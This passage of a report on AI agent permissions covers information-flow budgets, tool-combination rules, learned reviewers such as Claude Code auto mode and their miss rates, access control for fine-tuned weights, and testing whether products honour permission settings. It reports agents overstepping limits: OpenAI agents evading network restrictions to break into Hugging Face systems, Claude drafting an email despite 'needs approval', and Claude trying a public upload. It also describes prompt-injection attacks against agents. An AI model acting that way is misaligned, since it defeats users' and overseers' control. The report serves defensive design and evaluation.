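Jiang and colleagues also compare budgets with single labels. With m independent sinks, a system that gives each value one label needs up to 2^m labels, one for each combination of permitted sinks, whereas a budget needs one yes-or-no entry per sink. The practice's four sinks would require up to 16 labels or four entries, and 20 sinks would require up to 1,048,576 labels or 20 entries.

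Twenty yes-or-no entries can also take 1,048,576 different values, but nobody has to name each value or define how the values combine. This is an advantage only over simple labels, because FIDES's lists of readers already combine by intersection.

### What happened in the tests

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models, running each task three times with and without it. In 56 tasks, something such as a planted instruction or a mixture of restricted and public data pushed the agent towards an unauthorised flow. The other 26 were legitimate work, including reports, database lookups and approved messages.

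| Model | Unauthorised flows without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Every model completed all the legitimate tasks without ChainCaps, so the protection reduced task completion only slightly. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that concentrate on data leaks, so the first column doesn't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary offices.

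Many of the remaining leaks went through channels that the proxy can't monitor. For instance, an agent could write a script and run it later, or pass data between commands in a shell, the program that runs text commands. The dental agent has no tool for running scripts or shell commands, and it shouldn't get one.

The team also replayed recorded attacks against a model of FIDES. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks and the model of FIDES blocked 16.1%. This is weak evidence about the real FIDES, because the model used one simple label per value and left out the lists of readers.

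### Who can write the manifests

The budgets and tool limits come from manifests, and the quality of the manifests affected the results more than anything else. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues kept ChainCaps the same and varied only the manifests.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written to expert standard | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100.0% |
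| Naive | 27.3% | 50.0% |

With naive manifests, most attacks on the practice would succeed and half its legitimate work would fail. The theorem would still hold, but it guarantees only that data stays within the budgets somebody wrote. If a manifest describes `read_patient_notes` as an ordinary file reader whose results may go anywhere, ChainCaps will let the agent send the notes.

The checklist result is more encouraging, but judging by the percentages, the test could have included as few as 11 attacks, in which case the checklist would have missed only one. The test also wasn't a user study, so nobody knows how well the practice's manager would do with the same checklist.

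Software can catch some mistakes. ChainCaps includes a program that warns about sinks with unlimited scope, sources without a budget, and tools whose declared role doesn't match what they visibly do. If a tool has no manifest, it searches the tool's name and description for words that suggest a sink, and blocks the tool if it finds any. This search caught every sink in the team's collection but also flagged many harmless tools. APPA also accepts tools that nobody has labelled. A classifier may label their results, but the label can't be more permissive than a limit somebody declared beforehand.

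Based on the table for Anna's summary, the vendor and the manager could sensibly divide the work. The vendor knows what each tool does, so it can write the tool limits and list the sinks. The manager knows where the practice's data may go and can answer questions such as "May patient notes go into a message to the patient?" Three sources and four sinks make 12 such questions. They are about consequences and require no notation, so they should suit a non-expert better than a manifest does, although no published study seems to have tested this.

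### When restricted data enters the model's context

The calculation for Anna's summary assumed that ChainCaps had identified the inputs that went into the summary. Identifying them is easy when a tool takes one file and returns another, but much harder when a language model writes a sentence after reading ten inputs, because any of the ten could have influenced the sentence.

ChainCaps therefore keeps one more budget, for the model's context (all the text the model can see). Each new piece of data can only shrink this budget, and everything the model writes afterwards inherits it. Once the agent has read Anna's notes, the context budget allows output to go only to the manager's screen and the practice's records. ChainCaps then also blocks an ordinary reminder to the next patient, Ben, even though the reminder contains nothing from Anna's notes.

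This caution helps stop attacks, since ChainCaps blocked 7 percentage points fewer of them without context tracking. But it also blocks legitimate work. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate scenarios, compared with 20% when each task started with a fresh context. The practice should therefore make "read Anna's notes" and "send tomorrow's reminders" separate tasks, with nothing carried over.

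Hiding restricted data in variables, as FIDES does, keeps it out of the agent's context for longer. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further and gives the data to a second agent that can also call tools. The second agent returns a labelled result, which the first agent can pass on without reading. Ben's reminder would go out, but Anna's summary would stay inside because it would still carry the notes' label.

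Another option is to work out which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and in a test, an integrity policy based on its labels let through none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack. It kept the right labels for almost all of the attack inputs, but R4 doesn't allow any misses, because one dropped label could release a patient's notes.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked how much developers can gain by arranging several agents well. They simulated thousands of tasks without a language model. Each simulated agent kept the strictest label it had received, and the team counted the share of tool calls that involved sensitive data. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to the agents that needed it. With five agents and four sensitive calls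 in a task of 20 calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal arrangement.

Using more agents also helped, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few of them. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. Even the ideal arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a useful system needs some way to remove a label.

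### Who may approve a release

Removing a confidentiality label is called declassification. The practice would need to declassify part of Anna's notes for the agent to send that part to a specialist. Each release is an exception to R4, so it matters how much the release covers and who can grant it.

ChainCaps uses signed, single-use tokens. Each token covers one request to one sink and is tied to the history of the data involved. A token for sending Anna's X-ray report to a specialist can't release Ben's notes. The agent must not have access to the signing key, or it could approve its own requests.

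PRUDENTIA lets users endorse untrusted data but not declassify confidential data. Whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues prefer that users approve each call separately. They suggest that the approval prompt show the data's origin and its labels, which an attacker can't alter, but they didn't design or test one.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check that could run before any approval. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, a checker receives the outgoing text and every record the agent may have used. This lets it look for paraphrases and coded references, which a filter given only the message would miss. The checker returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could reveal what the records contain.

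The dentist is probably the right person to approve a release, because the practice manager can confirm that an address belongs to the specialist but may not know which findings the specialist needs. Even if the dentist approves each release, Yan's experiment suggests that an approval prompt is weak protection. If referrals are rare, the practice can do without releases by having the agent prepare the letter inside the practice and the dentist send it by hand.

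### Rules for whole combinations of tools

Following every value takes detailed manifests. A simpler approach is to decide which tools may appear in the same session at all.

Schneider and colleagues' Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) makes this decision before the agent starts. Each tool has a policy that covers, among other things, how sensitive its data is (from "public" to "restricted"), whether that data may leave the organisation, whether the tool sends data out, and in which parts of the network it may run. DSCC combines the policies by taking the strictest value for each setting. The session gets the highest sensitivity of any tool, any ban on sending data out applies to all the tools, and the tools may run only in network zones that every policy permits.

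Adding a tool can therefore tighten the combined policy but never loosen it. DSCC has to examine the full set, because three tools can conflict even if every pair is compatible. If one may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

For R4, DSCC would refuse to start a session that contains both `read_patient_notes` and `send_message`. This protects Anna's notes before the agent has read them, so nobody has to trace a summary of them. But such strict rules can also block harmless work. In the published example policies, every tool that sends data out also has a control that rejects any session with data above "public". If the practice copied these settings and classed its calendar as "internal", the agent couldn't read an appointment and send a reminder in the same session.

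Schneider and colleagues tried DSCC on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, and DSCC blocked 79.2% of all pairs of policies and 95.5% of all groups of three. In a looser mode, tools may process data above their clearance as long as the result keeps the higher sensitivity level, and DSCC blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. The email policy wasn't compatible with any other policy in either mode. These percentages describe one catalogue of policies and don't measure how many attacks DSCC would stop or how much useful work it would prevent.

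DSCC also has a part that runs while the agent works. It records the most sensitive data the agent has touched and ends the session if the agent then tries to send something out. Schneider and colleagues demonstrated this part on three invented scenarios.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, write their rules in a logic language, in which a solver derives decisions from facts about tools, tasks and earlier calls. In their main example, one tool reads records from a database and another updates a project on GitHub, a site for software teams. Each tool passes its own checks, and the task permits each call, but a rule about the combination blocks them. The same rule for the practice, in plain words, would be:

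```
block the workflow if
    one call reads patient notes, and
    a later call sends a message, and
    no exception covers this flow
```

A vendor could show this rule to the manager almost as it stands, unlike a table of budgets for 50 tools. But like ChainCaps's context budget, the rule would block Ben's harmless reminder after the agent has read Anna's notes, because it depends on the order of the calls and not on the contents of the message.

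ToolGuardian gets some of its facts by running each tool in a controlled environment, so it doesn't rely only on the tool's description. This could expose the PDF converter's secret uploads, which a budget based on its description would leave out. Ravindran and Deochake tested the method on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. With descriptions, system activity and observed effects as evidence, the logic rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, though all the harmless tools received restrictions. When the researchers added source code analysis, the rules rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones.

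For decisions during a task, the logic rules, an ordinary program, and a language model with the full policy in its prompt were all correct in all 20 scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score shows mainly that the rules work as intended. In a more informative comparison, they removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary program. It still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but wrongly allowed four of the eight combined ones.

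Both systems need experts to write their rules. Schneider and colleagues want a central security team to define the sensitivity levels and minimum requirements, and each tool's developer to write that tool's policy. They note that developers have an incentive to make their own policies permissive. When DSCC rejects a session, it identifies the tool and the control responsible, so people know where to start. Ravindran and Deochake found that running the solver took almost no time compared with choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules, adding exceptions for legitimate work and checking the results. A dental practice has neither a security team nor tool developers, so the vendor has to do all of this work.

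With only five tools, the practice can get much of the protection by splitting them between two agents. One gets `read_patient_notes` and no way to send anything, and the other gets the calendar, the contacts and `send_reminder`. The manager can check the split by reading each agent's short list of tools. It works only if the agents share no memory and the first can't save text anywhere the second can read, such as the comment field of an appointment.

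## What can be verified when parts of the system are learned

The split between two agents protects the notes even if both models behave badly. The practice could instead let one agent do both jobs and have a model check each outgoing message for patient data. The check would make leaks rarer, but nobody could guarantee that it would stop them all. A language model is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. What anyone can verify about an agent's access scope depends on where the system uses such components.

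### A limit that holds whatever the model outputs

Suppose that ordinary software checks every payment against R3 before it runs. Then every payment that runs is one that R3 allows. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chose the payment, so it covers a confused model, a manipulated one, and whatever model the vendor switches to next year:

```
for every possible output of the model:
    calls that run  ⊆  calls that the policy allows
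```

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends relying on arguments of this kind and assuming nothing about how the model behaves.

No such argument exists if a model decides whether a call may run, because nobody has written down which calls the model will allow after which conversations. Without that specification, one can only test the model on examples and count its errors. Cryptography also accepts a small chance of failure, but its bounds rest on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly, and an attacker can't improve the odds by rewording a request.

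The proof for payments depends on conditions that it doesn't establish. One is that the policy is correct, since software would enforce the faulty version of R3 that allows €700 a week just as reliably as the correct one.

The check must also cover every way an agent can cause the same effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, were supposed to use the internet only to download software packages through a shared service. They got the service to make other internet requests for them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Blocking the agents' direct connections didn't prevent this because the service could connect to the internet itself.

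Finally, the tools have to do what their descriptions state. Checking the payee and amount in a `pay_invoice` call is worthless if the tool pays somebody else. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a malicious calculator plugin that waits for a trigger and then misuses the agent's privileges. A tool that isn't malicious can cause the same problem. Claude Code once ran a network diagnostic command without asking for permission, as if it were harmless, although it could send data off the computer.

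### Where a model can sit

The table assumes that those conditions hold.

| Place of the model | What still holds | What has only an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The agent makes no call outside the policy | Whether it picks the right call among the permitted ones |
| Tool labeller | The software applies the rule that belongs to each stored label | Whether the label is right (Yan's model missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped) |
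| Policy writer | The software enforces the policy as written | Whether the policy means what the manager meant |
| Reviewer of single calls | Fixed prohibitions that the reviewer can't override | Every decision left to the reviewer |
| Inside a tool | The form of the tool's output, and which files and networks the tool can reach | Whether the content of the output is right |
| Weights trained on restricted data | Who may use the model | Which restricted facts turn up in an answer |

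The planner is the safest place for a model because its output is checked afterward. In Soteria, for instance, the monitor blocked every rule violation that the planning models still proposed.

Labellers and policy writers can do their work before the agent starts. A person can then inspect the result and freeze it, after which no model takes part in permission decisions. A model can compare the policy's English translation with the original sentence to make mistakes rarer, but this doesn't prove that none remain. A reviewer makes a new decision for every call, so there is never a finished result to inspect.

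### What a clean test shows

Suppose the vendor gives a reviewer 300 messages that it should block, and it blocks them all. If the reviewer's true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is just under 5%. The vendor can therefore rule out miss rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. For n clean tests, the upper bound is:

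```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a bound of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean tests. Lower confidence requires fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to show that about 45 clean runs are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence.

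After 300 clean tests, the reviewer could still let through as many as 10 leaks in every 1,000 messages it should block. A single miss among the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 16 in 1,000. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the vendor would need about 300,000 clean tests.

A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is also weak evidence that a rare failure has become rarer. Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely distinguishes them. By Kaur's formula, a clean run would need about 4,600 prompts to favour the lower rate by a factor of ten.

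The simple formula also assumes that the vendor fixed the number of tests in advance. A vendor that decides when to stop based on the results so far needs a stricter method. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers one that bounds the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the bound stays valid no matter when testing stops. In its simplest form, this method also requires independent inputs from one unchanging source.

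Real use breaks these assumptions in several ways. If the 300 messages were all about appointments and patients start writing about their medicines, the tests no longer represent the work. Three hundred rewordings of one message are not independent tests. After a model update, the reviewer in use is no longer the one the vendor tested. An attacker searches for a message that gets through instead of drawing messages at random. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until testing ends.

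In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a test of auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in the user's place. An outside firm made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate for each model. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, there were effectively only 72 independent tests per model, and the bound is about 4%. The firm had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the current ones.

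Willison (2026), a software developer, asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that within weeks a security researcher reported an attack that worked in three of five runs. Five runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that 0.4% was not a limit on what attackers can achieve.

In the same test, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under auto-review in Codex was 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and says in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version of auto-review, which could change the result.

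### Error rates of reviewers in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that immediately allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project. Every other action goes to a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither can mislead it. A fast check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the fast check flagged.

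Published miss rates for this one product range from 5.7% to 81%.

| Actions that auto mode should have stopped | Missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |
| The 91 of those 142 that reached the reviewing model | 70.3% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 11% |
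| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In the dental practice, a reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the Dentalia bill" as consent to pay a disputed invoice.

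The highest rates come from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact limits were easy to misread. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were file edits that never reached the reviewing model, because auto mode assumes that users can inspect and undo such edits later. The agent could often get the same effect by editing a file as by running a command, so some of the 81.0% of unauthorised actions that went through did so because the model never reviewed them, which is a failure of complete mediation rather than of judgement. But the model also allowed most of the unauthorised actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

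Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their test to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A model also labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with its labels on 44. The test still matters for non-expert overseers, because their requests are often vague in this way. Ji and colleagues ran it in the spring with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has changed the system since.

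The newer results are better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Across all the cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Narrowing a written policy can't cause new misses, because everything the old version blocked stays blocked.

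In the study with paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. People who reviewed each action in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of the overreach, so 13.6% isn't a general figure for human review.

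Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

How a vendor puts the question to a reviewer also matters. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests reviewers on 40 sets of four matched cases, in which the operation stays the same but the authorisation differs. A reviewer that only recognises dangerous-looking operations would not get all four right. Reviewers got all four right in 22 sets when given a plain request for a decision, and in 34 when the request was organised around a schema. Researchers wrote the cases, so the counts don't predict error rates in an office.

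A strict-sounding rule may still depend on a model. Claude Code's reviewing model is designed never to approve actions covered by "hard deny" rules, such as sending secrets outside, but it must first classify an action as covered. If a permission rule names a tool, ordinary software applies it before the reviewing model is involved.

### Tools that contain a model

Many tools now contain a model. A contract for an ordinary lookup tool can specify exactly that, given a patient's identifier, the tool returns the phone number in that patient's record. A contract for a tool that uses a model to summarise a supplier's letter might require the summary to contain every important point and no false ones. Nobody has defined "important" precisely enough for a proof, and even with a definition, no one could show that the model meets it for every letter.

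Some exact promises are still possible because software can restrict the output to "yes" or "no", cap its length, or cut the tool off from the network. A tool that judges whether an invoice looks genuine may be wrong, but R3 still limits what the agent can pay. The vendor should therefore write the contract for the software around the model and treat the model's answer as an untrusted value.

A contract could also be probabilistic, for example that a summary is accurate at least 95% of the time. Such guarantees weaken quickly when layers are combined. *Position* (2026) gives an illustrative case of three layers that work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. In the worst case, each layer fails on different requests, so the total failure rate is 5 + 10 + 8 = 23% and all three layers work on only 77% of requests.

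Adding a second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same leaks as the first. If each reviewer misses 10% of leaks, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss exactly the same ones. Reviewers built on the same model are likely to be closer to 10%, and an attacker can look for messages that get past both.

### Restricted data in a model's weights

Suppose the vendor fine-tunes a model on the practice's letters and patient notes, which means training it further on them, so that it writes in the practice's style. The model may later mention Anna's treatment in a message without ever calling `read_patient_notes`. Even ChainCaps's context tracking would miss this, because there was no read to record. At the tool boundary, the message looks as if it came from the model's general knowledge.

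*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, explains why the usual ways to stop a model from revealing restricted training data are inadequate. A model can reveal restricted facts without repeating any training text. An output filter can look for names or numbers, but it can't identify which training document an answer came from. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model, protects much less when many related records contain the same secret.

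Their solution is to let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. The model then can't reveal a document that its user isn't allowed to see. At the dental practice, all staff may read appointments, but only the dentist and the manager may read notes, so only those two may use a model trained on both. The receptionist needs a model trained without the notes.

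The rule becomes stricter when the agent writes to outsiders, because Bhatt and colleagues require that everyone involved in an exchange be authorised for the content. Patients may not read each other's records, so a model that drafts messages to patients should not be trained on notes or appointments, though it could be trained on the price list.

Training a model on more documents usually leaves fewer people who may use it, so large organisations have to choose which documents and users to combine. Finding the combination that covers the most document-user pairs is NP-complete, so Bhatt and colleagues start from existing access lists and expand them where possible. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

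*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one base model and a separately trained adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each group of documents with the same access rules. When someone asks a question, the system checks who is asking and switches on only the adapters for data they may read. A health clinic, one of the paper's examples, could have one adapter for clinical records and another for administration.

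A response counts as "relevant" if the model produced it using only the permitted adapters and the general weights. The access control is correct if every response is relevant. Correctness is provable because ordinary software selects the adapters. The proof covers only which weights the model used, so protecting the information still depends on someone having sorted the documents correctly. If a patient letter ended up among the administrative files, the administrative adapter would learn from it.

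To audit a finished system, Jayaraman and colleagues measure its "access advantage". They ask the model questions about one group of documents and compare how well it answers with that group's adapter and with an unrelated one. A large gap suggests that the separation works. But because the measure is an average, one leaked document would barely change it.

Other designs offer related guarantees. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) also isolates restricted data in adapters, and it combines the adapters' answers when several are relevant to a question. *DOMBA* (Segal et al., 2025) trains two models on documents with different access levels and averages their predictions in a way that keeps the result close to the lower probability. If one model gives a secret word a probability of 40% and the other gives it 0.1%, their harmonic mean is about 0.2%, so the combined model rarely outputs a secret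 that only one of the two has learned.

*Permit* (2026) points out that separate adapters become resource-intensive as roles and permission levels multiply. Training or instructing a single model to refuse people who lack permission takes fewer resources, but it reintroduces an error rate. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that such models may appear to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed policies. Separating restricted knowledge from general ability after training is also impractical. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a clean split as nearly impossible without damaging the model.

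For a small practice, the simplest solution is to keep patient notes out of training. The agent can instead read them through a tool when needed, and the enforcement point can check and label each read.

### Rules that need judgement

The case for learned reviewers is that some rules can't be adequately formalized. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for fixed enforcement but concedes that formal policy languages can't express how "do not share sensitive data" depends on context.

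R4 shows the difficulty. A fixed rule can keep anything taken from the notes out of a messaging tool, but it also blocks a harmless line telling Anna to bring her insurance card if the agent found that line in her notes. It lets through a medical detail that Anna mentioned in an email about parking, because the email isn't part of the notes. A model that reads the outgoing message could get both cases right.

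Overreach is similar, because whether an action goes beyond the task depends on what the person meant, and a rule written in advance can't settle that. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish a report on a public site instead. Auto mode stopped it. A list of approved destinations would also have stopped it if someone had written one.

A fair comparison also depends on what would replace the reviewer. A model that misses 11% of dangerous commands may be a clear improvement over a tired person clicking "approve", but that miss rate is hard to justify if a fixed rule could prevent such commands altogether.

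One reply is to make the judgement earlier. A model can help turn "sensitive" into a list of data types and permitted recipients, which the manager can correct before fixed software enforces it. Mistakes are still possible, but people can find them before the agent starts, and the same case gets the same answer every time. This works only for categories that someone thought of, so Anna's email about parking would still get through.

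### Dividing the work

A product can use both kinds of check if the reviewer, like Zhu and Wang's intent certificates, may only narrow what the policy allows:

```
calls that run = calls the policy allows ∩ calls the reviewer allows
```

If the reviewer can also grant exceptions, the policy is no longer a firm limit. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar separation, in which learned parts adjust how much data each task receives and a fixed firewall checks every exchange with the outside.

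At the dental practice, R1, R3 and the standard reminders need no judgement, so no model should be involved in checking them. The hard limit for R4 comes from keeping the notes away from any agent that can send messages, and out of its model's training data. If the manager also wants the agent to write free-text replies, a learned reviewer can check each draft for details that patients have volunteered and pass doubtful drafts to the manager. If the reviewer misses such a detail, the reply could expose something from a patient's email, but not from the notes.

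False alarms should be tolerable. Anthropic found that 0.4% of actions in ordinary use were wrongly blocked, which would average less than one a week for an agent that takes 200 actions a week. The vendor should publish the reviewer's miss rate and the number and kind of tests behind it, and measure the rate again after every model update. The limits on payments and notes don't need a new proof when the model changes.

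## Testing whether a running product keeps to its permissions

Limits on payments and notes protect the dental practice only if the product it buys applies them. Most products at least have the settings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agents as of April 2026 and found that policy settings, runtime approval and scope settings were each present in at least 14. The manager can't read the code behind a setting but can test it. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents this way, and most of their method takes more patience than training.

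### A test the manager can run

Adapted to the practice, their walkthrough has six steps:

1. Set up the agent in a private browser window or on a spare computer, using new accounts that contain only invented patients, suppliers and notes.
2. Look through the menus and write down every permission setting.
3. Grant one small permission, such as access to the test calendar.
4. Ask for a task that the current setting should allow.
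5. Repeat the request under each of the other settings, such as "ask" and "block", with a new session each time.
6. Withdraw the permission and make the same request again. Check whether the menus also show that the permission is gone.

The manager should look for the result in the account itself, for instance in the drafts folder or on the test phone, because the agent's report may be wrong.

A refusal doesn't prove that a setting works either. ChatGPT refused to send one of Michael and Roesner's emails because the text resembled a planted instruction, citing OpenAI's safety checks. If the model itself declines, it may never have sent a call to the enforcement point. A log of blocked calls would show whether the enforcement point blocked one. Without such a log, the manager can reword the request and try again.

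Agents can also behave differently from run to run, so Michael and Roesner repeated tests in fresh sessions when the results were surprising. A setting that passes a few tests may still fail often, though one failure is enough to show that it can fail.

### What the walkthrough found in 2026

Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner found these limits on user control in four of the five agents.

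| Agent | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Needs approval" for creating email drafts | Claude created a draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, with a notice suggesting that a new task would end it | The old session kept the access and could use it when reopened |
| Codex | Auto-review, off by default | Once on, it covered every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT agent mode, which works in a remote browser | None | The agent opened Gmail freely, although chat mode needed permission for it |

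In the Claude case, the browser's technical log showed that the request for the draft was labelled `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The user had picked a setting that reserved this decision for them, even if one could argue that a person who asks for a draft has already approved it and that a draft does little harm.

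Other web agents have similar problems. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, CHI, April 2026) surveyed 18 of them and found coarse permissions, missing or deceptive options for revoking them, and differences between what users selected on screen and the authorisation that took effect in the system. A walkthrough can expose those differences because it compares the menu with what happens in the account.

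### What the suppliers have changed since

Anthropic's help page on connectors, which link Claude to outside services, now points to a way to make Claude ask each time before using a particular tool, in chat and in Cowork. The page is undated, but it mentions a feature Anthropic launched on 5 November 2026, so this version is newer than the walkthrough. The option seems to address the problem with the email draft, although no independent retest has appeared. "Needs approval" is still available, but the developer Hartherz notes in *Claude: How to set up read-only access for MCP connectors* that it counts as "allowed" when Claude runs in auto mode. This is a single undated remark, but it is a good reason to choose "Blocked" for anything that must never happen.

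Up to 12 November, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no new way to withdraw folder access in Cowork, but they list two changes that make old sessions easier to reach. Since 7 July, Cowork has been able to run sessions remotely and save them to the user's account, so they are available on any device. On 16 September, Anthropic began offering Cowork's functions in every conversation. A tester should therefore reopen old sessions on each device.

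The Codex result needs a retest because OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's auto-review by the time of Anthropic's August comparison. The result for ChatGPT's agent mode describes the product as it was in early June 2026. Browser agents can have permission settings, such as the choice between allowing a single action and allowing all actions on a site that Anthropic describes in its undated guide to its Chrome extension.

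### Why withdrawing a permission can fail

Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission: AC4A, Progent, MiniScope, GAAP, IsolateGPT and IronCurtain. MiniScope and IsolateGPT allow changes only between sessions, so a user can't revoke a permission partway through a long session. Even if a product has a "remove" button, the agent may keep its access after the user presses it.

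One cause is overlap. Suppose the manager uses AC4A and lets the agent read the calendar for October 2026, then later for the whole of 2026. AC4A keeps both permissions. If the manager removes the one for October, the agent can still read October, because the permission for the year includes it. In general:

```
access that ends when you remove p
    = what p allows − what the remaining permissions allow
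```

For October, the result is nothing. AC4A warns about redundancy if the manager adds the permissions in the opposite order, but Sharma and Grossman otherwise leave overlaps to the user. A vendor could improve on this by using the subtraction that AC4A already uses to check calls to show the manager "The agent can still read October because of the permission for 2026".

Access can also continue after it is revoked because there are several copies of the permission. Cowork's old sessions each held their own, and an agent that hands work to sub-agents may give them tokens too. Chen and Su (2026) point out in an Internet-Draft that OAuth's existing revocation standard cancels tokens one at a time, so the sub-agents' tokens stay valid after the main agent loses its own. That revision of the draft expired on 29 October 2026. To cut off an agent, the practice should also disconnect it at the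 calendar or payment service and check there for other connections it set up.

Two of the 21 systems update their policy whenever the user allows or denies an action, and the user can't prevent or undo the update. If the manager once allowed an unusual €250 bill, such a system might approve similar bills from then on. In AC4A's "YOLO" mode, a model adds whatever permission the agent lacks, so a permission that the manager withdraws could return the next time the agent tries to use it. Sharma and Grossman call this mode insecure and recommend it only for experiments or where a log is enough.

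A permission can also be withdrawn too late to stop an action that has started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which revocation blocks a retry, but it remains unclear whether the original request went through. If the manager withdraws payment access while the bank is processing €180 for Dentalia, only the bank can confirm whether the money left. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated actions and, where the law or a contract requires it, lead to the deletion of data. Removing a permission in a menu may only invalidate the credentials.

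### What a useful record contains

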